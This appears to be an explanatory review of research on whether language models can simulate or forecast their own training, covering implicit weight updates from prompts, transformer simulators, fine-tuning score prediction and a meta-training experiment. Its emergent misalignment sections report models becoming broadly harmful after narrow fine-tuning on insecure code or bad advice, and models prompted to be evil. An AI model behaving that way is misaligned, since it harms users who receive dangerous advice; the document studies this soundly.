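There is an exact sense in which a prompt is equivalent to a change in a model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered a simplified transformer block, in which an attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network. Let W be the first matrix of the feed-forward network, a the attention output for the query alone, and a′ the attention output when the query comes with a prompt. They looked for a change ΔW that makes the network respond to a exactly as it would normally respond to a′:

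(W + ΔW) a = W a′

The smallest change that achieves this is

ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose W = [1, 2], and the attention output is (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it. The feed-forward network would compute 1 without the prompt and 1 + 2 = 3 with it. The formula gives ΔW = [2, 0], so the new weights are [3, 2]. They give 3 when applied to (1, 0), so the rest of the network receives the same value as it would with the original weights and the prompt.

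When W has several rows, each row of ΔW is a multiple of the same vector, aᵀ. This makes ΔW a rank-1 matrix, about the simplest change W can undergo. It doesn't affect W's output for inputs at right angles to a.

A real transformer block also adds its input to its output and rescales vectors. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to stacks of blocks that include this addition, where the prompt's effect also includes a change to a bias, a vector that the network adds to its output. They confirmed it in a 10-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) adapts the formulas to describe standard blocks more accurately and to cover every position in the text. Both groups tested the formulas on transformers trained for linear regression, but the equality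 follows from algebra and would hold for language models too.

This doesn't show that models fine-tune themselves, because the change in weights is different for every query. Suppose a second query has an attention output of (0, 1) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it. The formula now gives ΔW = [0, 1]. With the first query's change, [2, 0], the network would compute 2 for the second query instead of the correct 3. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later queries. The changes that Dherin and colleagues describe also differ from layer to layer, and the model never makes them, since they are only a mathematical description of what the prompt does.

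The description also applies to much more than learning. It holds for prompts without examples, for untrained networks, and for models that use a recurrent network in place of attention, because any change to the input of a layer has the same effect as some change to the layer's weights.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of a growing prompt as gradient descent. Each additional token changes the equivalent weights a little, and they write each change as a gradient step on a loss. But they concede that any sequence of additions can be written this way. For example, if a weight goes from 1 to 3 and then to 2, we can describe the changes as a gradient step on the loss −2w followed by one on the loss w, both with a learning rate of 1. We chose these losses to fit the steps, so they don't explain why the weight moved.

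The remaining information is in the size and direction of the steps. Each step reflects how much the next token changes the attention output, and is zero if the token doesn't change it. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, the steps add up to one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples, consistent with the construction for regression. In a transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the steps with the changes that fine-tuning makes to the feed-forward weights. The two pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at similar rates. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent network, the steps did not stabilize as the prompt got longer.

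They also looked for a single change in weights that would work for all queries. They computed the exact changes for up to 100 queries with the same prompt and found the one matrix that best approximated them all. In a one-layer transformer, the approximation also worked well for new queries when they computed it from enough queries. This is closer to fine-tuning, but again only in a small network trained on regression. It is an open question how well one fixed change could replace a prompt in a language model.

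### Induction heads and function vectors

In the comparisons so far, researchers started with gradient descent and checked whether in-context learning resembles it. Others have examined the models directly to find the parts that make in-context learning work.

One candidate is the induction head, the look-up circuit also found in the small transformers trained on Markov chains. If a story mentions "Marta Kowalczyk" and, a page later, "Marta" again, an induction head in a language model finds the token that followed "Marta" last time and raises the probability that the same token comes next. As Dai and colleagues note, Catherine Olsson and others reported in 2022 that such heads also respond to more abstract patterns and argued that they drive in-context learning.

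An induction head partly resembles gradient descent, since a single gradient step from a starting weight of zero also looks up similar examples. But gradient descent would ignore an example that the model can already predict, because its error is zero, whereas an induction head copies from any position that matches. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the values that a head passes on shrink as the model's predictions for the examples improve.

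The other candidate is the function vector, or task vector. Suppose the prompt is "hot → cold, tall → short, early →". On this account, the model condenses the examples into a vector in its activations that stands for the task of finding the opposite. Later layers then use the vector to apply the task to "early". Deutch and colleagues cite two groups that proposed this in 2023, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel respectively. The evidence comes from swap tests, in which researchers take the vector from a prompt with examples and insert it while the model reads a new word with no examples. The model then often performs the task on the new word.

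Function vectors fit well with the idea that a prompt mainly helps a model recognize a task. A prompt such as "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, Kenya →" doesn't contain the answer "Nairobi", and gradient descent on the two examples alone couldn't supply it. The model must have learned the capital of Kenya during training, and the examples only indicate which fact about Kenya the user wants. The network could still work out the task from the examples by gradient descent on an inner model, but a simpler procedure, such as averaging, might be enough. The memorizing circuit in the Markov chain networks produced its task vector by averaging.

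Dherin and colleagues point out that the change in bias in their formulas resembles a function vector. It does, but the formulas yield such a vector for any prompt and query, whatever the model is doing. Function vectors are a more substantial discovery because a vector taken from one prompt works in another.

The argument from resemblance requires a model to implement gradient descent internally. The evidence that language models do this is much weaker than the evidence for a single linear attention layer, whose trained weights matched weights constructed to perform gradient descent. Even if language models do fit an inner model by gradient descent, this would give them no direct practice at predicting how training would change their own weights.

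### Prompts and fine-tuning on artificial languages

In comparisons on ordinary tasks, the model may have seen the task, or even the test questions, during training. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented languages. On the strictest version of their test, where the wrong strings are a single edit away from correct ones, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With enough training strings, such as 512, all 18 models scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning. Their in-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the Qwen and Mistral models averaged 0.78 and the Llama-3 models 0.59. Larger or newer models weren't always better at this, as Llama-2-7B outperformed Llama-3.1-8B. If a prompt worked by fine-tuning the model, one would expect models that fine-tune equally well to be more alike in how they learn from prompts.

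The choice of symbols mattered too. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but wrote the strings in digits, Latin letters, or tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Fine-tuning worked well in every case. In-context learning was worst with the rare tokens, which suggests that it depends on how well the model's existing weights represent the symbols. Fine-tuning can improve those representations, but a prompt doesn't change the weights.

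Repetition also had opposite effects. Fine-tuning went over the same strings up to 50 times and often did best after several rounds, but repeating the strings in a prompt made in-context learning worse. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's limited length, since each repetition takes the place of a new string. Gradient descent, however, normally makes further progress by going over the same data again.

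The two methods did equally well on languages with changed grammar rules, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. They also produced similar string probabilities early on, with correlations of up to almost 0.8, but this may not reflect a shared way of learning. With little to learn from, both methods leave the model close to its original state, so both sets of probabilities stay close to the original ones. The later divergence is more informative because each method has had time to have its own effect by then.

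These experiments compare in-context learning with fine-tuning of the whole network, so they are evidence against self-fine-tuning but not against an inner model. Fine-tuning on a text can also change a model's behaviour in surprising ways that putting the same text in a prompt does not, which is further evidence that fine-tuning and in-context learning work differently.

### Learning from scores

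A prompt can contain scores instead of correct answers. A user might show a model eight of its earlier attempts at a task, each with a mark, and ask for a better one. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compare this with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm from reinforcement learning. REINFORCE changes a model's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely:

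θ ← θ + (η/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

Here θ is the set of weights, rᵢ is the score of output yᵢ, b is the average score, and π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives yᵢ. The sum estimates the gradient of the expected score, so this is gradient descent on the negative of the expected score.

Kaneko and Baldwin chose attention matrices that make each example's match score equal to its mark, rᵢ, and its value equal to a vector for its output, yᵢ. Linear attention then adds (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢ yᵢ to the model's current vector, which pulls it towards the outputs with high marks. This equals a REINFORCE step only if the marks average zero and the network's final matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and the step changes the current vector, not the model's weights. Like the construction for regression, this one shows what a model could do with certain weights, and Kaneko and Baldwin don't claim that trained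 models have them.

They did test whether trained models behave in a similar way. They gave five open models eight scored outputs at a time and measured how the prompt changed the probability of each output. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its probability ranged from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B to 0.71 for Llama3-70B. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. The models were using the scores, because the correlations fell to almost zero when the scores were shuffled. Erasing the activations at the positions of the scores also weakened the effect, most of all in the later layers.

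It is less clear that they use them as REINFORCE would. Kaneko and Baldwin took one real REINFORCE step with the same eight outputs and compared the resulting changes in probability with those from the prompt. The cosine similarity was above 0.45 for every model and task. But the prompt listed the outputs from worst to best and asked for one with a higher score, so a model that simply followed the instruction would also favour the better outputs. Any two methods that favour better outputs will agree to some extent. A more demanding test would compare in-context learning with several of these methods and see whether REINFORCE matches it best.

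Attention computes weighted sums, and both regression and reinforcement learning change a model by a weighted sum over examples. The same attention formula can therefore reproduce a step of either algorithm, depending on what the keys and values contain. To show that a language model runs one of these algorithms, researchers would have to find the errors or the centred scores in its activations, and show that changing them changes the answer as it would in the algorithm.

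## Can one transformer simulate another, and does a matching design help?

Attention can emulate other algorithms, including attention itself. Researchers have worked out weights that let one transformer run another transformer whose weights are part of the input. This shows that such a simulator can exist. There is much less evidence about whether training would produce one or whether language models contain one.

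### A universal simulator of attention

Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention*, took the universal Turing machine as their model, a single machine that can run any other machine from a description of it. Their network receives an attention layer's matrices together with an input, and returns what that layer would have returned. If X holds the input, with one token per row, the output is

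softmax(X A Xᵀ) X V

A is the product of the query and key matrices, so X A Xᵀ contains the match score for every pair of tokens. V is the value matrix, and the softmax works on each row separately. The formula uses only matrix products, a transpose and a softmax. Dutta and colleagues built a small transformer for each of these operations.

A transformer takes a sequence as input, so the construction writes every matrix out row by row. Transposing a matrix then only reorders the sequence. A matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and its transpose becomes 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. One attention head can do this reordering if each position copies from exactly one position in the original sequence.

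To compute the softmax, a feed-forward network replaces each number with its exponential, attention adds up the exponentials in each row, and the feed-forward network divides each exponential by its row's total. The simulator uses "hard" attention, which divides its weight equally among some positions and ignores the rest. This produces an average over those positions, so the feed-forward network multiplies by the number of those positions to get the sum.

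Matrix multiplication takes the most work. To multiply the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 1), attention first lines up the matching entries. The feed-forward network multiplies them to get 3 and 2, attention averages these to 2.5, and the feed-forward network doubles that to get 5. Each entry of the product needs its own such operation, so multiplying two 512-by-512 matrices takes more than 260,000 attention patterns, although the number of layers stays fixed.

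The construction has other limits. The simulated input can't have more tokens than each of its token vectors has entries. The simulator covers one layer, with any number of heads and a feed-forward network, so a deeper target needs a chain of simulators. It simulates encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in language models each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Dutta and colleagues wrote their simulator as a program and left training one to future work.

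### Fixed weights and changing prompts

In *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that two layers of softmax attention with frozen weights can emulate any attention head, to any desired precision, if the prompt contains that head's matrices. In one version of the proof, every token carries a copy of all the matrix entries alongside its own data. The first layer reconstructs the queries, keys and values that the target head would compute, and the second layer applies ordinary attention to them.

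The first layer's task is harder because it must multiply one part of its input by another. It approximates the result by covering the range of possible results with a grid and using very sharp attention to pick the grid point nearest the correct one. More heads allow a finer grid. Since an attention head can carry out a gradient step, the same frozen network can run one step of gradient descent with one prompt and a different algorithm with another.

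Hu and colleagues also trained such a network, on random inputs of 20 tokens with 24 numbers each. Its mean squared error fell from 3.47 with one head to 1.22 with four and 0.69 with twelve. This is a slower fall than they describe. If the error were roughly inversely proportional to the number of heads, as they say, it would have been about 0.29 with twelve. They trained separate parts of the network to produce the queries, keys and values. A language model learning from text would not get this help with the intermediate steps.

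In another of their experiments, a single frozen layer emulated linear regression, ridge regression and lasso, a variant of regression that sets some coefficients to zero. However, the prompt supplied the coefficients that gradient descent would have to find, so the layer only had to apply them to the data.

The simulator's own weights may hardly matter. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) puts the target's weights into the embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors before the first layer. Suppose the target has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. The first layer averages the tokens' vectors and multiplies the result by a matrix, and the second layer multiplies that by its query matrix. Multiplying before averaging gives the same result, so the embedding can do all the multiplications in advance and store the products side by side in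 one long vector. The simulator's fixed layers then only need to compute match scores, take averages and select the right part of the vector.

With several heads per layer, the vector needs a separate part for every route through the heads, and the number of routes multiplies with each layer. For the two-head networks that Liu and colleagues tested, with a vocabulary of 30, the construction needed 456 numbers per token with two layers, 1,024 with three and 2,280 with four. They proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any simulator that reproduces the target's attention weights exactly. With H heads in each of L layers, such a simulator needs at least H^(L/2) numbers per token, or about 10⁹⁵ for a network with GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads each.

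They also proved that almost any transformer with random weights is universal in this sense if its vectors are long enough. An untrained network can therefore simulate every transformer of a certain size when the embedding supplies everything specific to the target, so this ability is no sign of understanding transformers. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues found that untrained language models could match an algorithm perfectly, given a flexible enough translation.

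Liu and colleagues then trained only the input and output matrices, leaving the layers between them fixed. With random layers, the network was 94.4% accurate at judging whether parentheses balanced. On a task that required following a chain of look-ups, it scored only about 30 to 35%, where guessing gives 20%. Adding residual connections and layer normalization, two standard parts of a transformer, raised this to between 86% and 96%. The proof doesn't hold with normalization, so the theory doesn't explain this improvement. Gradient descent can evidently find useful embeddings for fixed layers, but these networks only had to learn a task, not simulate a given transformer.

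Under idealized assumptions, such as unlimited time and memory, transformers can run any computer program, including one that simulates a transformer. Liu and colleagues mention this more general route and point out that it isn't guaranteed to be efficient. Recurrent networks can also run any program under similar assumptions, so being able to simulate attention at all gives transformers no advantage over them.

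### How long a description would have to be

Suppose a prompt had to contain the weights of a model with 8 billion of them, and each token could carry 4,096. The description would take

8,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 1,950,000 tokens

A language model reading the prompt would have to compare about two trillion pairs of positions in each attention head, even without an input for the simulated model.

A network with simpler weights can be described in a shorter prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that a fixed transformer can emulate a feed-forward network from a prompt no longer than the sum of the ranks of the network's weight matrices, where a matrix's rank is its number of independent rows. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of full rank takes up to 4,096 tokens, again 4,096 weights per token, but one of rank 8 takes at most eight tokens.

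Both calculations assume that each token can be any list of numbers, but a token in an ordinary prompt has to come from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens gives 17 bits per token, just enough for one 16-bit weight. Without compression, 8 billion such weights would take at least 7.5 billion tokens. No language model could emulate another of similar size from a typed description, though it might emulate a single small attention head.

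Splitting up the work helps with a different limit, the length of the input. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) describes a simple program that simulates a transformer with a long input by repeatedly calling one that accepts only short inputs, passing it the necessary weights each time. The program has to keep track of the whole simulation outside the small transformer. Full attention over N tokens compares N² pairs, and a call with M tokens covers M² of them, so covering every pair takes about (N/M)² calls. For a million tokens handled a thousand at a time, that is a million calls.

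### A transformer that trains a smaller one

In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) built a network that runs a smaller language model, fine-tunes it on the prompt, and uses the updated version to predict the next tokens, all in a single forward pass. The outer network has just under 2 billion weights and the inner one has 125 million. They estimate that earlier constructions would have needed trillions of weights in the outer network to simulate a much simpler inner model.

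Fine-tuning has to change the inner model's weights during the outer network's forward pass, so Panigrahi and colleagues store those weights as activations, in extra tokens at the start of the input. To multiply a row of inner weights by an inner activation, the outer network treats the two as a key and a query, whose dot product is an attention score. Each extra token holds four rows of a weight matrix. The inner model's vectors have 768 numbers, so a 768-by-768 matrix takes up 192 tokens, and the outer network's vectors have 3,072 numbers.

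Running the inner model backwards is harder. An exact gradient would make the outer network orders of magnitude larger, so the construction uses approximations. To send a gradient g back through layer normalization, it computes

(f(x + εg) − f(x)) / ε

where f is the normalization, x is its input and ε is a small number. This only requires applying f twice. In attention layers, the construction passes the gradient back through the values, ignoring the queries and keys, and updates only the value matrix.

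An earlier objection to the idea that language models fine-tune themselves was that a layer has no information about what later layers will do with its output. This construction avoids the problem because the inner model is separate. The outer network's early layers run the inner model forwards and its later layers run it backwards, so the error signal is available when needed. Each further training step requires more layers, and Panigrahi and colleagues used at most three steps.

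They compared this simulated fine-tuning with the real thing on seven text classification tasks. The inner model was OPT-125M, from Meta's OPT family of open language models. The average accuracies were as follows:

| | No examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 68.6% | 50.5% |
| OPT-125M after ordinary fine-tuning | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| OPT-125M inside the outer network | 72.0% | 76.4% |
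| OPT-1.3B, an ordinary model ten times as large | 57.5% | 75.3% |

In the first column, training used the text of the question itself. The approximate gradients worked about as well as exact ones. They also improved GPT-2's predictions of Wikipedia text, though slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that simulation of smaller models might explain what existing language models can do, because their network performed about as well as the similarly sized OPT-1.3B. This is weak evidence, especially since the two differed by more than 14 percentage points when given no examples. Their network is also unlike an ordinary language model, because they set its weights by hand and let each position in the training part of the prompt attend to later tokens. They concede that their work gives limited insight into existing models.

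The outer network is about 16 times as large as the model it trains, so it can't use this method to train a copy of itself and compute how fine-tuning would change its own weights.

### Programs that suit a transformer

The constructions so far come from people who knew which algorithm they wanted. Training has to find an algorithm from examples, and the network's design might make some algorithms much easier to find than others.

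RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and others introduced in 2021, describes what a transformer can compute. A RASP program can change each element of a sequence separately, as a feed-forward network does. It can also let each position select others by a rule and combine their contents, as attention does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. For example, to count how often the current letter has appeared so far, each position selects itself and all earlier positions with the same letter, then counts them. At the last letter of "banana", the count is 3.

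In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, to predict when a transformer trained on short problems will also solve longer ones. They conjectured that this is likely if a single short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs. On one task, counting from one number to another, transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens performed almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150.

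The best support for the conjecture comes from tasks that transformers normally fail to extend to longer inputs, such as parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even number of a given symbol. Zhou and colleagues changed the format of parity and addition problems, including the intermediate steps the model wrote down, so that a short RASP-L program could solve them. Transformers trained from scratch on the new format did much better on longer inputs. The problems were the same, so the improvement came from making the solution fit the transformer's design.

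Other researchers doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically and may not find the short program among them. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the existence of a short program predicts success, not that a trained network's weights resemble those of the program.

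A later version of the conjecture uses a language called C-RASP, which can count and compare. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* as the most predictive account they know of. C-RASP can't express parity (whether a symbol appears an even or odd number of times) in general, but it can if the string contains at most k copies of the symbol. Under the conjecture, transformers should therefore learn this limited version and extend it to longer strings, but they fail to do so even with k = 50.

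Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by the amount of training data needed. Their upper bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with k for limited parity. The bound is only polynomial in k for checking whether the symbol occurs more than k times, and transformers generalized to longer strings much better on that task. An upper bound doesn't prove that learning parity requires so many examples, but the difference agrees with the experiments and suggests that the size of a program matters as well as whether one exists.

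These results support the idea that a matching design helps, as long as the match is between the network and a solution to the task. A task about transformers doesn't necessarily have a solution that suits a transformer. Dutta and colleagues wrote their simulator of attention in RASP, and it uses more attention operations as the matrices get larger. The RASP-L conjecture requires a short program that works at every length, and this simulator isn't one. A shorter program may exist, but so far the conjecture gives no reason to expect transformers to learn easily to simulate attention. Parity may suit a recurrent network better than a transformer, since the recurrent network needs only one bit of memory, which it flips whenever the symbol being counted appears.

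### Exact weights that training misses

In 2019, Keyulu Xu and others explored a more general version of the same idea, called algorithmic alignment. A network is aligned with an algorithm if its parts correspond to the algorithm's steps, so that each part only has to learn a simple function. Such a network should need fewer training examples than one that has to discover the whole procedure.

Finding shortest paths on a map is a good example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance d of every place v from the start, using its neighbours u:

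d(v) ← min over u of [ d(u) + length(u, v) ]

A graph neural network also repeatedly updates each node of a graph from its neighbours, so it only needs to learn the addition and the minimum. A plain feed-forward network would also have to learn the repetition and the structure of the map.

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) tested how much it helps to match a network's design to an algorithm. They used graph attention networks, in which each node attends to its neighbours. A transformer is much like a graph attention network in which every node is a neighbour of every other. They used a technique called neural compilation to work out weights that carry out an algorithm exactly, and applied it to Bellman–Ford and to breadth-first search, which explores a graph one level at a time. A minimal network for Bellman–Ford needed about 500 weights. They then trained ordinary networks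 on examples and tested them on larger graphs.

The trained networks averaged 94.8% on breadth-first search and 86.6% on Bellman–Ford. On depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, they averaged only 11.8%, although they scored about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that the gap between the two searches arises because breadth-first search can process many nodes at once, whereas depth-first search has to take them in order. The length of the worked steps in the training data didn't explain the gap, since accuracy was still 92.9% when the researchers made breadth-first search list its steps one at a time.

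Even the successful networks did not follow the algorithm closely. Their attention resembled that of the exact version in the first few steps and then diverged. Accuracy was a poor guide to how closely a network's internal steps matched the algorithm. On breadth-first search, accuracy reached 98.7% when the training data contained no intermediate steps, so the networks didn't need to be shown the algorithm to get the right answers. Starting from the exact weights didn't always help, because further training sometimes moved the network away from them.

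Saldyt and Kambhampati use the term "expressivity–trainability gap" for the difference between what a network could compute and what it learns. Their networks were small and not language models, so the gap might be narrower in a large transformer. But in these experiments, a good match between design and algorithm made high accuracy likely and still did not make the network learn that algorithm. If Saldyt and Kambhampati are right about parallelism, a network should learn to simulate a single attention layer more easily than a deep transformer, whose layers have to run in order.

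### From weights back to a program

Running a transformer is different from explaining it. A system could explain one by turning its weights into a readable program that does the same thing. People have done this for very simple transformers. For example, Lutz and colleagues reduced their trained linear-attention networks to a short update rule.

Another network might learn to do this translation. The compiler Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can generate as many pairs of programs and weights as they like and train a network to recover the program from the weights. But a network trained on these pairs might fail on ordinary transformers, because compiled weights are mostly zeros and store each variable separately, while training usually spreads information over many weights. As with the graph networks, a trained model may also not follow any program that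 a person would have written.

The design of a network that translates weights into programs might not matter much. A transformer that reads another transformer's weights treats them as data, as a recurrent network would, and neither has to run them. To find out whether a matching design helps, researchers could train both on the same pairs of transformer weights and programs, then repeat the comparison with weights from compiled recurrent networks. Training a network to describe activations, which are specific to one input, is a separate approach.

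Language models can also simulate a small transformer by doing the arithmetic in writing. For one attention head with 10 tokens of 8 numbers each, the formula softmax(X A Xᵀ) X V takes 2,880 multiplications and 100 exponentials. A model that can code could instead write a few lines of Python for a computer to run. A recurrent network that was as good at arithmetic or programming could use either method equally well, and neither requires the model to apply its own attention to the matrices in the prompt. A correct answer would therefore be little evidence that the model contains a simulator. Showing that it does would take a swap test on the activations thought to hold the described head's queries, keys and match scores.

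## Can models predict what training will do?

A model could predict the outcome of a training run without simulating it, but "the outcome" can mean several things. Suppose a company is about to fine-tune a language model on 5,000 customer conversations. Someone might ask how the next update will change the weights, what score the model will reach on a test, how its behaviour will change on other subjects, or whether a different training method would work better.

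Researchers have compared language models' forecasts of behaviour with simple baselines, and their forecasts of AI experiments' results with those of human experts and ordinary regression. The best-documented predictors of a fine-tuning run's score are not language models. There seems to be no published test of whether language models can forecast weight updates.

### The next weight update

To compute an update exactly, a model needs the current weights, the batch of examples and the learning rate. For a network with one or two weights this is simple arithmetic, and a model that writes code could do it for much larger ones. For a network whose weights don't fit in a prompt, the question has to be less detailed. One could ask how much a training step on example A will help with example B. If the step is small, the loss on B changes by about

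−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

A training step on example A lowers the loss on example B if their gradients point in similar directions. In the one-weight network used earlier, with w = 1, the example (2, 6) has a gradient of −8 and (1, 3) has a gradient of −2. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on (2, 6) should lower the loss on (1, 3) by about 0.16, and the actual drop is 0.157. For a language model, one might guess from the text alone that a step on French verbs helps more with other French verbs than with algebra. Nobody seems to have measured how well language models make such guesses.

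It also seems that no study has compared how well models predict the results of gradient descent and of an unrelated optimizer, such as an evolutionary method that tries random changes to the weights and keeps those that reduce the loss. If models predicted the results of gradient descent better than those of an equally simple evolutionary method, that would be some evidence of a special competence, although their training data also contains far more about gradient descent.

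### The score of a fine-tuning run

*TuneAhead* predicts fine-tuning scores with a statistical model that does not resemble a transformer. It describes each planned run by features of the dataset, such as its size, diversity and repetitiveness, and by measurements from a short trial run, such as how stable the loss and gradients are. The project used more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. On 370 runs held out for testing, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the true score. These predictions were more accurate than extrapolating from the early part of each run. The trial run provides information about the training being predicted that a model working from a written description would not have. Still, *TuneAhead*'s accuracy is a high standard for such a model to meet.

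A related problem is predicting which of two models will do better after the same fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a model with a billion weights and compared all 1,225 pairs. The obvious indicator is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Choosing the model with the better perplexity was wrong more than 60% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

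They also tried in-context learning as an indicator. If a prompt worked like a small dose of fine-tuning, a model's score on a task with examples in its prompt should be a good predictor of its score on that task after fine-tuning. This indicator picked the better model in 57% of pairs for commonsense questions, but in only 47% for factual questions answered from memory. In-context scores on a different task, answering questions from retrieved documents, picked the better model in about 70% of pairs in both cases. A classifier that combined all the indicators reached 73 to 75%. In-context scores therefore help predict the results of fine-tuning, but apparently not because a prompt works like a small dose of it.

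Some of the error in such predictions is unavoidable, because identical runs can end with different scores. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the expected squared error of the best possible predictor into two parts:

E[Var(R | I∞)] + E[Var(R | I_c) − Var(R | I∞)]

R is the final score, I_c is the information available after a trial run that uses an amount of computation c, and I∞ is what an unlimited trial would reveal. More computation can't reduce the left-hand part. The right-hand part shrinks, but under the paper's assumptions no faster than c to the power −α, where α depends on the task. If α is 0.5, halving that part takes at least four times as much computation. For some tasks, a description of the data and model is nearly enough, but for others, such as math word problems, the useful information appears late in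 the trial. A model that predicted its own training would face the same limits if it had the same information.

### Emergent misalignment

Predicting how training on one subject will affect behaviour on others is harder. In 2025, Jan Betley and others discovered by accident that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. When training on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes a model harmful across many other subjects, the effect is called emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other datasets.

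The training loss doesn't require the model to become more harmful in general, but it allows this, since a change that makes the model more harmful can also make insecure code more likely. Anna Soligo and others have argued that this broad change is easier to induce than one confined to writing insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment depends more closely on the training data than suggested by the common explanation that the model takes on an evil persona. Before any harmful training, they ran the original models on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts from real chats, and measured how far the activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers. The closer a test prompt was to the training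 average, the more harmful the answers were. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training.

This is roughly what we would expect from gradient descent, since an update to a layer most affects inputs similar to those in the training data. It is still surprising that such a simple measure works so well, because a real network has many layers and its activations shift during training.

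The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, although many other layers gave similar results. For the three advice datasets, the nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may leave more room for harmful answers. Distance also failed to predict the effects of paraphrasing a prompt or adding a random token to it, which could change harmfulness a great deal. A direction in activation space that they fitted to the fine-tuned models' behaviour predicted these effects better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

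Changing the format of the training data while keeping its meaning reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. For example, bad medical advice had less effect when the researchers rewrote it as code. Someone predicting a dataset's effects from its moral content alone would miss this.

So a model's activations contain information about how training will change its behaviour, at least for this kind of training. But Li and colleagues extracted that information from outside the model, with a distance calculation, and the model itself may be unable to use it.

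### Why a prompt doesn't reproduce it

The simplest way to get a model to predict the effects of its own fine-tuning would be to put some of the training examples in its prompt and see how it answers other questions. This can work when the questions are the same kind as the examples. It generally fails for emergent misalignment, which appears after fine-tuning on insecure code but not when the code is in the prompt.

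A likely reason is that examples in a prompt are evidence only about the current conversation. After ten pieces of insecure code, a question about ethics looks like a change of subject, so the model can answer as it usually would. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every question, so the change can affect its answers on other subjects.

Nikita Afonin and others have reported broad misalignment from narrow examples in a prompt, so the failure isn't universal. But when a prompt does make a model harmful, the pattern of harm can differ from the one fine-tuning produces. Li and colleagues put eight harmful answers to general questions in the prompts of four models. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged +0.43, compared with −0.75 for the same models after fine-tuning on insecure code. With a plain instruction to be evil, it was −0.08. The prompts did not contain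 the insecure code, so these results don't compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same data. They do show that the behavior of a model playing an evil character is a poor guide to where fine-tuning will cause harm.

### Training a model to forecast its own fine-tuning

Tianyi Qiu, in an Anthropic Fellows project with Alex Cloud and Fabien Roger as mentors, tried to train this gap away. The aim was a model that could answer the question "how would I behave after fine-tuning on examples like these?" The method, which they call meta-training, works as follows:

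1. Choose two domains, such as career advice and financial advice.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of slightly harmful career advice.
3. Ask this copy a question about finance and record its answer, which might be to put everything into the stock market.
4. Show the original model some of the career examples followed by the finance question, and train it to give the answer that the copy gave.

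After doing this for many pairs of domains, the model should be able to forecast the results for new pairs without any further fine-tuning.

The main experiment used 100 domains of advice, 50 of them for meta-training, which gave 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of an example domain and a question domain. The researchers tested the model on pairs in which the example domain, the question domain, or both were new. A judge model rated from 0 to 100 how harmful the forecast answers and the fine-tuned copies' real answers were, and the researchers measured the typical difference between the two ratings.

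One baseline was the original model with the examples in its prompt and no meta-training. Two stronger baselines shuffled the real results. The first mixed up which training data had produced each result but kept the question domain correct, while the second mixed up the question domains but kept the training data correct. A forecaster that beats both shuffled baselines must be using information about the training data and the question.

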